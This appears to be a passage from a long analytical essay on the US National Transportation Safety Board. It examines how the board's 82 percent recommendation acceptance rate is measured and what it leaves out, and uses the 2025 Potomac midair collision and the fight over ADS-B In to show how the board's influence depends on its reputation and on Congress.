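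There also seems to have been a real decline that the headline did not show. From 2007 to 2012 the board closed 610 recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard, 381 of them (62 percent) as acceptable. On the same basis, the share for these recipients up to the later 2000s was 73 percent. Closures roughly doubled in 2010, and the board may have been clearing out old refusals, which may explain some of the drop. But the share was already below 65 percent in the three years before that, when there were fewer closures.

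### What happened to 187 recommendations

A better method is to track what became of a group of recommendations from the same period. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025, *Safety*) does this for all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. Roggow chose those years because the board had finished investigating accidents from that period. The board sent 131 of the recommendations to the FAA and most of the others to manufacturers and associations.

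Roggow took each recommendation's status on 31 January 2025, when even the newest was five years old:

| Position after 5 to 10 years | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished acceptably | 80 | 43% |
| Open, with an acceptable plan | 55 | 29% |
| Unacceptable, open or closed | 43 | 23% |
| Reconsidered or no longer applicable | 9 | 5% |

The board's formula gives 76 percent for this group, six points below the headline figure, but recipients had finished carrying out fewer than half of the recommendations. Both figures are correct, though the second probably better answers most people's question about how often recipients do what the board recommends.

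Some of the nine recommendations that the formula excludes arguably count as successes. The board closed four as "reconsidered", usually because the recipient had already acted in the weeks before the formal recommendation arrived. The other five had gone to organisations that no longer existed.

Roggow also read the recommendations and classified them by what they asked for, using categories adapted from an international system for coding accidents. He then used software to score the words in letters between the board and its recipients as positive or negative. The tone was slightly positive for most recipients, but letters about recommendations with an unacceptable status contained about twice as many very negative words. This difference is to be expected because the board bases the status partly on those letters.

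Roggow's classification of the requests is more useful, but he did the coding alone and did not check whether he would classify the same recommendation the same way twice. He also ran no statistical tests on the differences between groups. His status counts come straight from the board's database, so these limits don't affect them.

InvestigateTV, a television news programme, and journalists at Indiana University counted over a longer period. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reports that the board had sent the FAA 1,396 aviation recommendations since 2000, and that nearly a quarter ended with an unacceptable response or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. In the board's tallies from the later 2000s, closed recommendations of those two kinds made up 16 percent of all those it had ever sent the FAA. The categories may not match exactly, but the difference also suggests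 that the FAA has refused recommendations more often in recent decades than the cumulative rate implies.

### The board grades its own record

If the board wants to look influential, it has a reason to grade responses to its recommendations generously, and nobody outside the board can overrule its grades. The grade "Acceptable alternate action" leaves the most room for generosity.

Among Department of Transportation recipients, 784 finished recommendations and 39 open ones counted as acceptable alternatives. Counting them all as refusals would lower the acceptance rate from 82 percent to 68 percent. That would be far too harsh, since many alternatives were presumably as good as the original idea. Generous grading of alternatives could therefore be inflating the rate by some points, but not enough to make a poor record look good.

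The board also has a reason to grade strictly. An "unacceptable" rating is one of its few sanctions, and its members cite it when they want Congress or the press to put pressure on a recipient. If they called a weak response acceptable, they would lose their argument that the recipient should do more. This reasoning is convincing for prominent recommendations but less so for obscure ones, where the board may simply want to close the file.

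The FAA's figure of about 80 percent isn't independent confirmation, because the FAA also benefits from a high rate, which shows that it listens. Roggow and InvestigateTV used the board's own labels, so they don't test the grading either.

Official audits have covered subjects other than these grades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020) examined how the board chose the issues on its Most Wanted List. The annual report that contains the 82 percent figure includes an independent auditor's report on the board's financial statements. A proper test of the grades would have outside engineers read the requests and responses for a random sample of recommendations and judge whether each recipient had done what was needed.

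### Small requests count as much as large ones

Every acceptance counts equally, whether it adds a line to a manual or leads to a rule that costs airlines hundreds of millions of dollars. AVweb's report of an 82 percent success rate listed recently resolved recommendations that show how varied the total is. One led to pilots' charts that show high ground more clearly, after an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 160 people. Another dealt with inspecting and replacing heaters on certain older jets to prevent fires.

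The board could have an 82 percent acceptance rate even if recipients refused most of its major recommendations. Roggow's study gives this concern some support. More than half of the recommendations concerned company policy, management, staffing or regulation, and these made up a larger share of the unacceptable responses than of the acceptable ones. Rules and company policies are usually harder to change than a part or a checklist.

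But it's hard to say which requests are large. A cheap change can save many lives if it removes a common cause of accidents, while an expensive one may address something that happens once in thirty years. Small requests don't always succeed, either. In 2016 the board asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use recent mid-air collisions as examples in controllers' training and to brief their staff on the mistakes controllers had made. The companies did both, but the board rated the FAA's response to both requests unacceptable.

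The board could weight each recommendation by the number of deaths it might prevent, but it would have to estimate those numbers itself, which would give critics another self-assessment to distrust. It would be simpler to publish separate acceptance rates for recommendations that need a new federal rule and those that don't. That wouldn't measure importance, but it would show whether the overall acceptance rate depends on recommendations that don't need a rule, which are easier to carry out.

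### Delay

A change made in three months and one made in twenty years count equally toward the acceptance rate. In Roggow's group, the recommendations the board had closed took a median of 1,463 days, or four years, and the slowest took almost eight. The real delays are longer, because those figures leave out the 69 recommendations still open.

News21, a reporting programme for journalism students, found far worse cases. According to its report *Travel Safety Recommendations Ignored for Years*, the Federal Railroad Administration took 36 years from the board's first recommendation to settle on a passenger car design that improved people's chances of surviving a crash. If the board is satisfied with the result, such a case counts toward the acceptance rate just as a prompt repair does.

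The board has some protection against this, because it can grade a slow response "unacceptable", which counts against the acceptance rate until the recipient catches up. Once the recipient finishes, the grade changes to acceptable and the rate no longer reflects the delay.

The dates of closure can also make a response look slower than it was. In 2018 the board urgently asked the FAA to ban commercial open-door flights on which passengers wore harnesses they couldn't quickly release. The FAA banned them three days later, but the board took 129 days to close the recommendation. The FAA also acted on an urgent request about wiring in a type of Piper aircraft, issuing its order more than two months before the closure. But a delay of a few months in closing recommendations can't explain a median of four years, and urgent requests are rare, accounting for only two of Roggow's 187 recommendations.

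### Asking for what it expects to get

A board could raise its acceptance rate by dropping recommendations that the FAA was sure to refuse, or by recommending things that a manufacturer had already decided to do. The second is realistic under the party system, because companies take part in the investigation and can start on a remedy months before the board votes. Vascik and colleagues count this early action among the system's benefits. But when a company later accepts the recommendation, its acceptance may be weak evidence of the board's power to persuade.

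The grading rules deal with part of this problem by labeling a recommendation "reconsidered" and leaving it out of the acceptance rate if the recipient had already complied. But a company that had decided on the change and not finished it would still count as accepting the recommendation.

The board seems willing to make recommendations that are likely to be refused. It asked for a refit of voice recorders on existing aircraft although the cost made a refusal likely, and it kept asking after the FAA refused. Of the 187 recommendations in Roggow's study, the board had repeated 15 at least once. Two of those, about recording and monitoring flight data on charter aircraft, were still open with unacceptable responses after the board had repeated them five and six times.

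That evidence comes only from the recommendations the board issued. Nobody can count the ideas that staff never wrote down because they expected the FAA to reject them. Even with perfect records, it would be hard to say what rate is best. The Maritime Administration accepted all eight of its graded recommendations, which might mean that it was cooperative or that the board asked for very little. Similarly, either a persuasive board or a timid one could have an acceptance rate of 82 percent.

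### Did accidents become rarer?

Acceptance means only that someone changed a rule, a manual or a machine to the NTSB's satisfaction. The board doesn't measure the effects of those changes, and has said that it conducts no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

Vascik and colleagues searched the accident record for a change in airline safety around the time of the act that made the board independent. They treated that act as the final step towards planned adaptation in aviation. They couldn't readily get figures for American airlines alone, so they used worldwide figures and argued that the two sets followed similar trends.

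Raw counts of airline deaths are a poor measure of how dangerous a flight was, because the number of flights was growing fast throughout the period. The counts seem to favour the board, since deaths continued to rise after the NTSB opened in 1967 and appeared to fall after it became independent.

The rate of fatal accidents per million departures, however, had been falling since 1950, and it fell faster before the board became independent than afterwards. Vascik and colleagues accept this, but point out that early safety efforts in any industry deal with the cheapest and easiest problems, so later progress tends to slow.

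Slower improvement in the airline accident rate after 1975 wouldn't show that the board achieved nothing. A rate that halves every ten years falls from 40 to 20 in the first decade but only from 10 to 5 in the third. The accident rate does show, however, that airline safety was improving quickly before the NTSB became independent, and it has no obvious break that could be attributed to the board.

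Vascik and colleagues therefore rely on examples. Their best concerns turbine disks, the fast-spinning parts inside a jet engine that can burst through its casing if they crack. Manufacturers and the FAA had acted quickly after fatal disk failures. After a later series of failures that killed nobody, the board recommended new inspections and the FAA required them. Vascik and colleagues think this would have been unlikely without the board. No airline wanted to pay for extra inspections unless its competitors had to pay too, and the FAA was under no public pressure to act.

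They describe a similar case involving poorly designed landing gear, where many of the failures happened abroad. They also credit the board with helping to change how airline crews work together, after cockpit culture contributed to several accidents in the 1960s and 1970s. They argue that airlines would have had trouble imposing such changes on powerful unions, and that the FAA would have struggled to write rules without the board's evidence.

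Vascik and colleagues conclude from dozens of such cases that the board makes the most difference when a change is expensive, the public hasn't noticed the problem, people can avoid the blame, or everyone has to act together. This is plausible and fits the missing voice recordings, which the public knew little about until the near-collisions of 2023. But each example depends on a guess about what the FAA and the industry would have done without the board. The FAA could have learned about cracked disks from airlines and engine makers, for example. All three examples also come from a 2005 NTSB publication, and the NTSB isn't a neutral source on its own importance.

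General aviation, which is mostly private flying, is a problem for the simplest version of Vascik and colleagues' argument. The board investigates these accidents too, yet by their estimate the accident rate is about 40 times the airline rate. For business aircraft and small commuter services, it was about six times the airline rate. They conclude that the board has been less successful in these parts of aviation.

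The gap in accident rates between airlines and private flying suggests that good investigations aren't enough. At an airline, the training department, the maintenance organisation and the FAA inspector can all put a recommendation into effect, but a private pilot may never hear of it. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because private flying has less experienced pilots and simpler aircraft, so it would be more dangerous even if the board had reduced both rates by the same proportion.

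### Why the accident record can't settle it

Woolard (2026) makes a stronger claim than Vascik and colleagues. In *Divided by Design*, an undergraduate history thesis at Drew University, she argues that separating the investigator from the regulator was the "necessary precondition" for lasting improvements in airline safety. Part of her evidence is that the steepest falls in accident rates between 1950 and 2024 correlate closely with reforms to government oversight of aviation.

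Those reforms include the creation of the FAA in 1958, around the time airlines were switching to jets. A later fall in accidents might be due to the new regulator, more reliable engines, better air traffic control or all three, but the NTSB didn't exist yet. Woolard accepts that technology, money and training also mattered, but argues that the institutions allowed them to work. Accident rates can't confirm that, because they would look much the same if the institutions had helped only a little.

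Another weakness of the comparison with the years before 1975 is that the government had been investigating air accidents since 1926, so only the investigators' independence changed in 1975. The accident record can therefore at best show whether independence made investigation more useful, but not how much investigation itself improved safety. And if Vascik and colleagues are right that worldwide rates followed American ones, an American reform is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The board may have helped other countries too, since they fly American aircraft, but better engines and navigation also spread around the world and could also explain the pattern.

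Accidents would often be expected to fall after a reform even if the reform had no effect. Congress tends to reform safety agencies after bad accidents, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody changes anything.

Comparing kinds of transport doesn't show whether the board's recommendations made transport safer. Roggow cites research finding that commercial aviation, already one of the safest ways to travel, gained far more new safety rules between 2002 and 2009 than other modes did. One reason was that investigators had examined major fatal crashes and regulators had acted on the recommendations. But commercial aviation also had a strict regulator, a few large operators and frightened customers, which would tend to make flying safer even without the board.

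Tracking the particular hazards that the board identified would be more useful than tracking the whole accident rate, because it would be closer to the board's actual work. Researchers could compare how often each hazard caused accidents after recipients accepted a recommendation about it with how often it did after they refused one. They would have to allow for the possibility that recipients accept the cheapest and most effective recommendations first.

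Most of the existing evidence of this kind is about what happened while recipients delayed. News21 counted more than 710 deaths over 30 years in crashes involving ice on the wings, while the FAA was considering the board's recommendations on icing. Not all of those people would have lived if the FAA had acted at once, because some crashes had other causes too and some of the proposed measures might not have worked.

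## What happens when the regulator refuses?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest air accident since November 2001. Less than three months earlier, the FAA had told the NTSB that it would not extend its rules on equipment that helps pilots see nearby aircraft. The board has since asked for that equipment again, found the FAA's answer unsatisfactory, and taken its case to Congress.

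### Seventy-five feet

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the board's full analysis of the accident to a Senate committee. The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller, who needed more space between arrivals, asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead. Only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year.

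The path to runway 33 crossed Route 4, a helicopter route along the river's east bank. A helicopter over the shoreline at the route's 200-foot limit would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent. In the board's sample, 260 of the 523 flights on that part of the route went above the limit at some point. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error its design allowed. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

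When the controller pointed out the jet, the helicopter's instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and would stay clear. This arrangement, known as visual separation, left only the pilots' eyesight to keep the two aircraft apart. The instructor was probably looking at a different aeroplane, one of several lined up for runway 1. The controller later told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone aboard the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

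The board determined the probable cause on 27 January 2026. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the board blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, for not regularly reviewing its routes and data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation.

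### The warnings

In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or abolishing that section of Route 4 and kept proposing changes in later years. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they didn't adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for movements on the ground.

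An FAA order required a yearly review of every helicopter route chart, but the agency couldn't give the board a record of any review of the Washington chart. It also had data that showed the danger. Its radar records show 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two river routes came within 500 feet of each other. Another FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls.

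Most of these warnings came from the FAA's own controllers and computers, so the agency ignored its own staff at least as much as it ignored the NTSB. But the board also listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier collision-avoidance recommendations as a contributing factor, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. That finding deserves some caution because the board was judging the effects of ignoring its own advice.

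### What ADS-B In would have done

ADS-B stands for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast. ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's position, and since 1 January 2020 most aircraft in busy American airspace have had to carry it. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts, shows the pilot where nearby aircraft are, and can sound an alert. The FAA doesn't require ADS-B In, so owners have had to pay for equipment that sends a signal other pilots may not be able to receive.

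The jet had an older collision-warning system, which announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact without saying where to look. It would normally then tell the pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed those instructions below 900 feet to avoid false alarms. In the board's simulation, an ADS-B In system would have given the crew the helicopter's direction, height and distance 59 seconds before the collision, and again at 35 seconds.

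Those 59 seconds have become the main argument for the equipment, but the board said only that earlier information could have let the crew avoid the collision. The crew were busy with a difficult turn close to the ground, and the alert would not have told them what to do. FLYING's account of the extra warning time also assumes that the helicopter was broadcasting its position, which it wasn't.

The board also simulated an app on the tablets the helicopter crew already had with them, and calculated that it could have alerted the crew 48 seconds before impact. Army pilots told investigators that they rarely looked at the tablets during low flight and couldn't hear them over the noise. The board therefore recommended a cockpit display with an alert that pilots can hear.

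### Why the FAA hadn't required it

The NTSB dates its position on ADS-B In to 2008. After two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require the equipment on air tours in crowded areas. It wrote again in October 2023, arguing that not requiring the equipment on charter and other small commercial passenger flights was inconsistent with the level of safety the FAA expected for them. The FAA answered in November 2024 that its existing rules "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety" and that it would not pursue more at that time.

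Even if the FAA had agreed in 2024, the jet probably wouldn't have had ADS-B In. The request concerned air tours and small commercial operators, while the American flight was a scheduled airline service under different rules. Only a much broader requirement, like the one the board now recommends, would have covered it.

The FAA became more favourable to requiring ADS-B In after the crash. At the board's hearing in the summer of 2025, a senior air traffic official said the agency supported requiring it on new aircraft, and on all aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out was already compulsory. In July 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

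### Fifty recommendations and eleven bad grades

The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). They went to these recipients:

| Recipient | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | 33 | Require ADS-B In; limit airline flights at the airport in each half-hour; show helicopter routes on pilots' approach charts; publish a database of close encounters |
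| US Army | 8 | Monitor helicopter flight data; teach crews how airliners use the airport; find out why pilots don't file safety reports |
| Department of Transportation, Department of War (formerly Defense) and RTCA, which writes technical standards for aviation | 9 | Audit the FAA's safety management; put ADS-B In on military aircraft; finish the standard for a helicopter collision-avoidance system |

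The FAA can act quickly on a recommendation. The board had already made two urgent ones on 11 March 2025, and in one it asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 or its opposite end was in use. Three days later, the FAA removed that part of the route from the charts altogether, and the board graded the response "exceeds recommended action". The change needed no new equipment, and after 67 deaths nobody was likely to defend the route.

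The later recommendations did less well. On 14 September 2026 the board called the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Reuters). One of these responses was on ADS-B In, where the FAA had not said whether it would write a rule. The FAA said it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart.

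Not all 11 are necessarily refusals, since slow progress can earn the same grade. The FAA didn't necessarily accept the other 22 either, and Shepardson doesn't give their grades. Some may have had acceptable plans, and the board may not have graded others yet. If all 22 had acceptable plans, the board's usual formula would give an acceptance rate of 67 percent. If only 11 did and the board had not yet graded the rest, the rate would be 50 percent.

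Neither figure is comparable to the 82 percent headline rate. These recommendations were less than eight months old, so most of the grades probably reflected what the FAA said it would do. The headline rate consists mainly of recommendations that the board has closed, often after years of argument. A bad first grade can still turn into an acceptance, as it did with 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft, and a promising plan can come to nothing.

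If Congress orders the FAA to require ADS-B In, the board will probably close that recommendation as acceptable too. The acceptance rate will then rise slightly, even though the FAA acted only when it had no choice. The rate counts changes that Congress compelled along with those the board achieved by persuasion.

### The appeal to Congress

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in July 2025, before the investigation ended. It would require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory and limit the military's freedom to fly without broadcasting. The Senate passed it unanimously in December. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz* lists the White House and the Department of War as supporters, and FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* also lists the FAA.

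The House voted on the bill on 24 February 2026 (Francis, *Preventing the Next Tragedy*, 2026). House leaders used a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and the bill fell one vote short. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support because of the bill's requirements for military aircraft, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. AVweb reported that other opponents objected to the cost and called ADS-B an "emerging technology". That description is hard to defend, because the broadcasting half of the system had been compulsory for six years.

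House committee leaders had their own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, which they said would address all 50 recommendations. Two days after the vote, Homendy and Graham (2026) told them in a letter that the board could not support the bill as written. The board's other two members and three senior staff also signed the letter.

The NTSB explained why in a point-by-point analysis of the bill. On ADS-B In, the bill required only equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, and the equipment did not have to be switched on. In much of the airspace where aircraft must broadcast, the requirement would have applied only to turbine-powered civil aircraft, leaving out most small private planes. A committee would first have negotiated the details, and the FAA's final rule would have had to follow the committee's recommendations. The NTSB thought this whole part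 of the bill would damage its efforts to get ADS-B In adopted.

Elsewhere the bill often ordered studies where the board had wanted action. The board wanted technology that warns controllers when two radio calls block each other, but the bill only ordered an assessment of its feasibility. The board approved of several other sections, including half-hourly limits on flights at Reagan National. For ADS-B In, the board suggested that Congress simply order the FAA to carry out the recommendation, citing it by number, as Congress had done after investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX.

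The board's objections seem to have worked. House leaders met its staff over the following weeks and rewrote the bill. On 25 March the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said that the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had completed the required actions. The House passed the revised bill in April by 396 votes to 10. The board has no vote in Congress, but House leaders had promised to carry out its recommendations and had trouble defending a bill that the board said did not do so.

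Its approval didn't end the dispute between the two chambers. Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still thought the House bill too weak. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that Congress had left for its summer recess without a final bill and that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps. That was a little harsh on the FAA, which had closed the dangerous part of Route 4. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that the FAA has also stopped controllers there from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other.

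On 17 November 2026 Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle with House leaders to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that the negotiators had not yet agreed on military aircraft or produced a text. The military provisions were still unsettled in December, when the Army postponed plans to resume helicopter training near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before its term ends in early January 2027, both bills lapse.

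Even after a quick agreement, the requirement could take years to take full effect. According to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), the Senate bill gave owners until 31 December 2031 to comply and let many light private aircraft use cheaper equipment such as portable receivers. But the Black Hawk's tablets show the risk of relying on a portable device that the pilot may not see or hear.

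### The FAA's case, and the board's reply

The FAA has to consider things, such as cost, that the board can leave out of a recommendation. Homendy told senators that American Airlines had spent about $50,000 per aircraft to fit the equipment. A rule that made airlines refit 5,000 airliners at that price would cost them $250 million. If the equipment then prevented one collision that would have killed 67 people, the cost would be about $3.7 million for each life saved. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the rule would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

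But the FAA would have to estimate the chance both that such a collision would happen without the rule and that the equipment would prevent it. If that chance were one in four, the cost would rise to about $15 million per life saved and the rule would fail the cost-benefit test. These numbers are only illustrative, but the outcome can depend heavily on a guess about a rare event. The rule would be even harder to justify for private aircraft, because there are far more of them and they carry fewer people.

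Some of the board's other requests may not be feasible. The FAA has had a standard since 1994 for radios that prevent two calls from blocking each other, but only one manufacturer has won approval for such a radio. The collision-avoidance system that the board wants on helicopters isn't on sale because its technical standard is unfinished. The board allowed for this by asking RTCA to finish the standard before the FAA requires the system.

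A safety measure can also create new risks. Without visual separation, controllers at Reagan National would have to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. The board acknowledges in its analysis that always doing this would mean holding helicopters, sending some airliners around for another approach and giving controllers more work.

The FAA's legal authority is limited too. It can't simply order the Army to install equipment, and federal rules let military aircraft stop broadcasting on sensitive missions. To require equipment on civil aircraft, the FAA has to go through formal rulemaking, which the board doesn't need to do before making a recommendation.

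Homendy replies that the technology already exists and that manufacturers offer it on new aircraft. She told the Senate that for decades the board had issued recommendations after similar collisions and seen them "rejected, sidelined or just plain ignored". The board also thinks pilots can't overcome the limits of eyesight by trying harder. It cites research suggesting that, in daylight and at a typical closing speed, a pilot's chance of spotting another aircraft reaches 85 percent only 12 seconds before a collision.

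A cost-benefit analysis that counts mainly past deaths will make a collision look unlikely until one happens. The FAA could have based its estimate on near misses instead, but it wasn't using its radar records to track them. Cost doesn't explain why the FAA also failed to carry out the yearly chart reviews that its own order required, or to give its controllers a proper answer about Route 4. Neither needed a new rule or expensive equipment.

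The FAA therefore has a reasonable case for caution about private aircraft and unfinished technology. Its case is much weaker for airliners, where the equipment is available and a single collision can kill many people, and it has almost no justification for the missing reviews.

### Thirty-eight years for automatic brakes

The board's campaign for automatic train control was an earlier version of this dispute. The campaign began in 1970, after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut. The modern form, positive train control, tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. The railways objected to the expense, and for decades their regulator did not require the technology nationwide.

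The Chatsworth collision of 12 September 2008 killed 25 people. The commuter train had run a red signal, and its driver had been sending text messages. Congress passed a law requiring positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials, and the president signed it on 16 October, less than five weeks after the crash.

| | Positive train control | ADS-B In |
|---|---|---|
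| The board's position dates from | 1970 | 2008 |
| Accident that moved Congress | Chatsworth, September 2008 (25 deaths) | Washington, January 2025 (67 deaths) |
| Law | October 2008 | None by early December 2026 |
| Installation | Finished at the end of 2020 | Due by the end of 2031 under the Senate's bill |

The Federal Railroad Administration later estimated that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as its safety benefits. A regulator that had to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs could hardly have required the system on its own. Congress doesn't have to show this, which helps explain why Bedford would rather have an order from Congress than write an ADS-B In rule himself.

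But Congress is an unreliable place to appeal. It acted on train control a few weeks after the Chatsworth accident, which was 38 years after the board first asked. The negotiations over ADS-B In have already lasted much longer than those few weeks. Both issues got lawmakers' attention only after a single accident killed many people. A hazard that kills two or three people at a time in private planes is less likely to get that attention, even if it kills more people over the years.

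## Why does the board's influence depend on its reputation?

Congress seldom orders a change on the NTSB's behalf, so the board usually has to persuade. In a statement on its website that Vascik and colleagues quote, the board says it has no formal authority to regulate, so "our effectiveness depends on our reputation" for thorough, accurate and independent investigations and for timely, well-considered recommendations. Jim Hall, who chaired the board in the 1990s, described its influence in much the same way but added that recommendations had to be "realistic and feasible". By his account, the board can lose credibility by asking for the impossible as well as by getting a cause wrong.

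### How a finding puts pressure on a regulator

Suppose the board reports that a type of cargo hold needs a smoke detector, and the FAA refuses to require one. If few people trust the board, the FAA can say that the finding is mistaken. But if Congress, the airlines and the press trust it, the FAA has to argue about cost or timing. The danger is already on the public record, so officials can't claim that nobody warned them if a fire later brings down an aircraft.

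In May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner caused it to crash in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. Hall wrote that the crash "proved the wisdom" of recommendations the board had made eight years earlier. Fire protection for such holds followed. But the FAA had tolerated the board's disapproval for eight years, and the political consequences became serious only after people died.

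The board's warnings are harder to dismiss when earlier ones have proved right, but a mistake gives everyone who receives a later warning a reason to doubt it. Mistakes probably have the larger effect, since one wrong finding about a famous crash could do more harm to the board's reputation than a dozen sound reports on obscure crashes could repair.

Vascik and colleagues list five ways the board uses its credibility: press briefings, the party system, recommendations, public hearings and final reports. Most take the argument to a new audience, a tactic the researchers call a "change of venue". Even if a letter doesn't persuade an FAA engineer, the FAA's administrator may have to answer a senator who has read the report. The board's investigation manual names Congress, industry, the media and the public as important audiences, and tells staff to write for an educated lay reader.

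Vascik and colleagues also expect publication to help courts hold companies accountable. This legal pressure is weaker than political pressure, because federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits.

### Reputation as a source of power

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed the best-known theory of how reputation gives an agency power. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the Food and Drug Administration, he treats reputation as a set of beliefs about an agency's abilities and duties. Legislators, companies, scientists and journalists may each believe different things, so an agency can please one audience and annoy another. He distinguishes four dimensions of reputation. His book is about drug regulation, so the last column below applies his scheme to the NTSB.

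| Dimension | What an audience wants to know | What could damage it at the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | Does the agency do its job well? | Reports that arrive years late |
| Moral | Is it honest, and does it protect the right people? | Signs that it had shielded an airline or a regulator |
| Technical | Does it have the necessary skill? | A wrong cause, or staff who can't follow new technology |
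| Procedural | Does it follow fair rules? | Private lobbying of its members |

The Food and Drug Administration, Carpenter's main case, can keep a medicine off the market, so companies would have to take it seriously even if they thought poorly of it. The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so it has to rely on its reputation. Carpenter's theory explains why a good reputation is worth having, but the FDA case can't show that reputation is enough without legal force.

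In *The National Transportation Safety Board*, Fielding, Lo and Yang (2011) proposed the board as a model for dealing with risk in other industries, including finance, and described a paradox of "less regulatory authority yielding greater influence". In a 2010 working-paper version, Fielding and colleagues gave part of the credit to the board's practice of letting all interested parties take part in its investigations, which they thought produced definitive analyses and advice that people could act on.

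A lack of authority might help in other ways too. The board has no rules of its own to defend, and a mechanic may speak more freely to an investigator who can't fine his employer.

The board can subpoena evidence, and the Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations, so "paradox" is too strong a word for its influence. But it can't require new equipment in every airliner. The FAA or Congress has to do that. The board's lack of regulatory authority probably makes it more credible, and that credibility is useful because somebody else has the power to act and has to explain any refusal.

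### What would count as evidence

In a 2005 statement for its thirtieth anniversary as a separate agency, the NTSB said that its reputation for impartiality and technical competence had enabled it to achieve an acceptance rate above 80 percent, but it offered no test of this claim. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) is more cautious, and says that the agency's full impact can be difficult to quantify because success means injuries that didn't happen.

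A proper test of whether the board's influence depends on its reputation would compare cases in which that reputation differed. Researchers could check whether recipients refused more recommendations after the board had made a well-publicised mistake. They could also compare responses to similar recommendations from thorough and cursory investigations, or read the FAA's internal papers to see whether officials worried about the board's standing or only about the cost. Neither the board nor Vascik and colleagues have done any of this.

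The board brings the same reputation to private flying as to airlines, but it has had much less success with private flying. In 2012 it investigated nearly 1,500 accidents in general aviation and only 27 involving airlines. Vascik and colleagues think public attention explains part of the difference, because an airline crash makes millions of passengers think about their own risk, while a private crash may be news in only one town. They also point out that four airlines carry most American passengers, while tens of thousands of people and firms operate private aircraft. This rough comparison can't separate the two explanations, but it suggests that a good reputation achieves little unless the public is paying attention and somebody is able to act.

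The remaining evidence comes from individual cases and is mixed. House leaders rewrote their air safety bill in 2026 within a month of the board's public objections, which they probably wouldn't have done for a body that nobody respected. Yet the board was also respected during the 38 years in which it failed to get automatic train control. It's believable that reputation gives the board influence, and it probably helps most when a decision-maker has to defend a choice in public soon after a disaster. Nobody has measured how much of the acceptance rate it explains.

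### Why the board lets companies in

The party system is the most obvious threat to this reputation. But the board needs outside help because its small staff can't include a specialist in every engine, flight computer and braking system, and often only a part's designers fully understand it.

The FAA is automatically a party to aviation investigations. NTSB's *The Party System* says the board otherwise has complete discretion over whom to admit, and admits only organisations with expertise it can use. The board's guidance calls participation "a privilege" that confers no rights, and excludes lawyers, anyone pursuing a lawsuit, and anyone who represents claimants or insurers (NTSB). The exclusion is meant to keep litigation out of the inquiry, but it also keeps out an engineer working for the victims' families, while the manufacturer's engineer can take part.

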